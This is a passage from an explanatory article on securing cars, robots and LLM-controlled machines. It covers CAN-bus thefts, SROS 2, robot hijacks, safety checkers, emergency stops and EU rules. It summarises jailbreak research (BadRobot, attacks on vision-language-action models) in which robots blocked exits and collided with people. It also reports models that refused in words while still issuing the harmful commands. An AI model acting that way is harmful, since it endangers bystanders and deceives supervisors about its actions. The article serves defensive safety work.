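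Australian police are still dealing with similar thefts. Victoria Police's *800 key cloning devices seized as police confront escalating car theft* (2026) estimates that thieves with electronic devices steal more than 10,000 vehicles a year in the state. Suspected thefts of Toyota LandCruisers with these devices rose from 241 in 2024 to 846 in 2025. These figures include thefts with cloned and reprogrammed keys, so they don't show how many thieves used the CAN bus. In Queensland, police allege that a group stole 60 LandCruisers and Prados, worth about 8 million Australian dollars, by connecting to the CAN bus.

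Toyota says it improved the security of three models in 2025, including the LandCruiser 300. But Stopford reports in *How Toyota plans to combat widespread theft of its vehicles* that owners of existing cars can't get the changes, even as a software update. The company has also promised an add-on immobiliser. Victoria Police recommend a lock for the diagnostic port. The lock is cheap and owners can fit it themselves, but it doesn't protect the wiring behind a headlight.

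Nobody seems to publish how many cars authenticate messages on their internal buses, and carmakers have a reason to keep quiet. Toyota did not describe its improvements. By late 2026, message authentication had been available for years and carmakers were legally required to consider the risk, but buyers still couldn't easily find out whether a particular car authenticated its messages. Most cars on the road predate the rules and will stay in use for another decade or more.

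### Robots with the security switched off

Suppose the waterworks buys a four-legged robot that walks through the pump rooms and photographs gauges. Its software may well use the Robot Operating System (ROS), which, despite its name, is a set of tools and a messaging system. One program publishes camera images under a named topic, another publishes movement commands, and other programs subscribe to the topics they need.

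The original ROS had no security and relied on keeping outsiders off the network. Its successor, ROS 2, has a set of tools called SROS 2, which developers can turn on to add certificates, encryption and rules about which program may use which topic. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that teams often leave security out altogether because it takes a lot of work to configure and the certificates are hard to manage. Water utilities gave CISA much the same reasons.

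In 2022, Deng and colleagues found three design flaws in SROS 2 that could let someone keep access they should have lost. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, reports that the maintainers acknowledged and mitigated the flaws. It calls access rules for topics necessary but not sufficient, and recommends that robots in critical infrastructure also follow industrial standards such as IEC 62443. Under those standards, the waterworks would put its robot in its own network zone.

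As with CAN, a valid certificate doesn't guarantee that the data is true. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that SROS 2 protects a message only once it has entered the messaging system. If something causes the robot's camera to capture a false image, the robot signs and encrypts that image.

Commercial robots have had more basic weaknesses. In 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, drove them around their owners' homes and shouted insults through the speakers. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in several of Unitree's four-legged and humanoid robots that let an attacker within radio range take full control. A compromised robot could then take over others nearby. Such a robot would pose an extra risk in a plant because it carries an active radio into locked areas.

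### Orders from anyone in earshot

A robot that takes spoken orders through a language model has a version of the Modbus problem, because any visitor can give it orders unless it reliably recognises voices or faces. Some visitors will try a jailbreak, which is a request worded to get a model past its safety training.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a study called BadRobot that tested three robot control frameworks with 230 malicious requests, including requests for physical harm, sabotage and invasion of privacy. All three frameworks were susceptible. Robots blocked emergency exits and deliberately collided with people.

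BadRobot also found that a model may refuse a request in words and still produce the commands that carry it out, as *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) explains. A supervisor who only listened to the robot would think it had refused. Any check therefore has to cover the commands, as with the approval screen at the waterworks.

These tests used models that are now about two years old, and the best models have since become much harder to mislead. That may help robots less than it helps office software. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. The survey reports work in which misleading text could make common models of this type produce any movement they were capable of, and the effect often lasted for many steps. These models are trained mainly to move objects, so there is less reason to expect them to refuse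 anything.

*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) describes how one compromised robot can spread unsafe actions to the rest of its team. Authentication between the robots wouldn't prevent this, because the bad instructions would come from a genuine member of the team.

### Checking a plan and checking a movement

A robot's command checker has a harder job than the tank's, because a harmful plan may consist entirely of ordinary movements. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes several attempts. The best known, RoboGuard, works in two stages:

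1. A separate language model turns general safety rules, such as "don't block exits", into logical conditions about the objects in the current scene.
2. A fixed program compares the robot's plan with those conditions before the robot moves.

RoboGuard's developers reported in 2025 that it cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. The fixed program is as predictable as the one that guards the tank, but a language model writes the conditions, and it may misread the scene or leave something out. The benefit of using the model is that nobody has to write a rule for every doorway in advance.

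Other designs check movement instead of plans. Some use barrier functions, which slow the robot as it nears an obstacle. Another changes the planned path only as much as needed to keep a safety margin.

At the waterworks, the robot might need both a plan check and a movement check. Suppose a visitor tells it to stand in the doorway of the chlorine store while a technician is inside. A movement check would allow this because the robot touches nothing, so only a plan check could stop it. If the robot is instead on its way to read a gauge and the technician steps in front of it, the plan is harmless and only a movement check can prevent the collision.

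Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They kept the robot's agent the same and varied the safeguards, which acted on the robot's perception, plan or movements. No safeguard was best in every setting. This suggests that an owner should combine safeguards, although each one added makes it more likely that a harmless request will be refused.

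### When stopping does harm

A plant's safety system usually responds to a dangerous fault by shutting down the process. On a road, stopping is often the wrong response. Suppose a car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, and the next driver, travelling at 120 km/h, first sees it from 100 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, their car travels 50 metres before braking starts. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs another 79 metres to stop. That makes 129 metres in total, so it hits the stationary car at about 73 km/h.

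Automated cars therefore use a minimal-risk manoeuvre instead of a plain stop. The car might switch on its hazard lights, slow gradually and pull onto the shoulder, or leave the motorway if it can still drive safely. The best choice depends on what has failed, so a car that can no longer detect other traffic shouldn't change lanes.

A minimal-risk manoeuvre needs working steering, brakes and sensors, whereas the tank's float switch needs only a spring and gravity. If an attacker controls the steering, the manoeuvre offers no protection if it uses the same steering computer. Carmakers can provide a second computer with its own power supply and sensors, but it must be able to drive the car briefly, which makes it much more complicated than a relief valve.

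The manoeuvre can also be the wrong thing to do. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. Staying put would have been safer, but the taxi had not recognised that she was underneath.

Handing control to a person is a poor alternative. Under an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, the car asks the driver to take over and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins the manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, it travels 333 metres in that time. A person can't approve individual brake commands, so the main way to keep a language model out of active control in a car is to give it no route to the brakes.

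A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated cars in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026) says the draft, numbered Regulation 185, counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, a period that ends in early 2027. In May 2026, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of its tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The new phrase is more accurate because a car stopped on the shoulder of a motorway is still in some danger.

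### Three ways to stop a robot

Cutting a robot's power can also hurt someone. An arm might drop what it is holding, and a two-legged robot falls over. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three types of stop.

| Type of stop | What happens | Drawback for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Power goes off immediately | A load may fall, and a walking robot may collapse |
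| Category 1 | The robot comes to a controlled stop, then power goes off | The control system has to work for another moment |
| Category 2 | The robot comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The robot can still move if its software tells it to |

Designers can make the first two less dangerous. Many arms have spring-applied brakes that hold the arm in place when the power fails, and some grippers stay closed without power. Neither needs a message to work. But staff also need a way to move an arm without power, in case it has trapped somebody's hand.

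Cutting power to the waterworks' robot immediately would be acceptable in an empty corridor but dangerous on a staircase with a technician below. Commanding it to crouch before switching off is better, as long as its software still responds. If it doesn't, cutting the power is the only option left. Keeping the robot off the stairs in the first place is easier, with a locked gate if necessary.

An emergency stop should not depend on the software that chooses the robot's actions. On a fixed arm, the button usually opens a safety circuit that removes power whatever the robot's program is doing. A mobile robot needs a button on its body and often a wireless one too. Designers normally make the robot stop when the wireless signal disappears, because a wireless stop command could no longer reach it. This means anyone who can jam the signal can stop the robot, which is another reason to make sure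 stopping is safe.

### Limits that no message can raise

If a robot can't always stop safely, limiting how hard it can hit someone becomes more important. The energy of a collision depends on the robot's mass *m* and its speed *v*:

E = ½ · m · v²

A 60-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has 67.5 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.25 metres per second, it has 1.9 joules, or one thirty-sixth as much. A weak motor or low gearing physically limits the robot's speed. A separate safety controller that cuts the drive above a certain speed is more flexible, but somebody has to protect its settings, as the attack on the Saudi refinery showed.

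The speed limit works against an outsider, a misled model and a model that makes its own mistakes, because none of them can make the robot faster. But a robot that moves at 0.25 metres per second needs almost seven minutes to walk 100 metres. The owner could allow a higher speed where a scanner detects nobody nearby, but safety would then depend on the scanner. A low speed also doesn't help if the robot is carrying a knife or a bottle of acid, so the owner needs a rule about what it may carry.

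ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers many of these measures. The 2025 edition, the first major revision since 2011, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, including limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. It also adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. The standard applies to industrial robots and the work cells around them, so it doesn't cover a robot vacuum cleaner or a humanoid in someone's home.

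### What changes in January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation will make some of this law from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. (Older articles often give 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as a list from the consultancy IBF Solutions shows.) Control systems will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and connecting another device to a machine must not make the machine dangerous. If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, the manufacturer must also keep it within its defined task and space, which resembles a command checker's list of permitted actions.

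In January 2026, groups representing manufacturers asked for the cybersecurity clauses to be postponed until 11 December 2027, when a related EU law on connected products takes full effect (CEMA, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026). IBF Solutions notes that the technical standard meant to help manufacturers comply was running late. The complaint is fair, since a company can hardly design a robot to a standard that doesn't exist yet.

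In July 2026, the EU amended its rules so that the main technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine will come from the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The January deadline did not change, according to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* by Intertek, a company that tests products for manufacturers.

Machines that manufacturers put on the market before the deadline can stay in use under the old directive. A robot the waterworks buys in December 2026 may therefore have no protection against a forged command, and the waterworks could legally keep it for as long as it runs. The waterworks would have to rely on its own measures, such as a separate network, a low speed limit and a stop button that works without the software.
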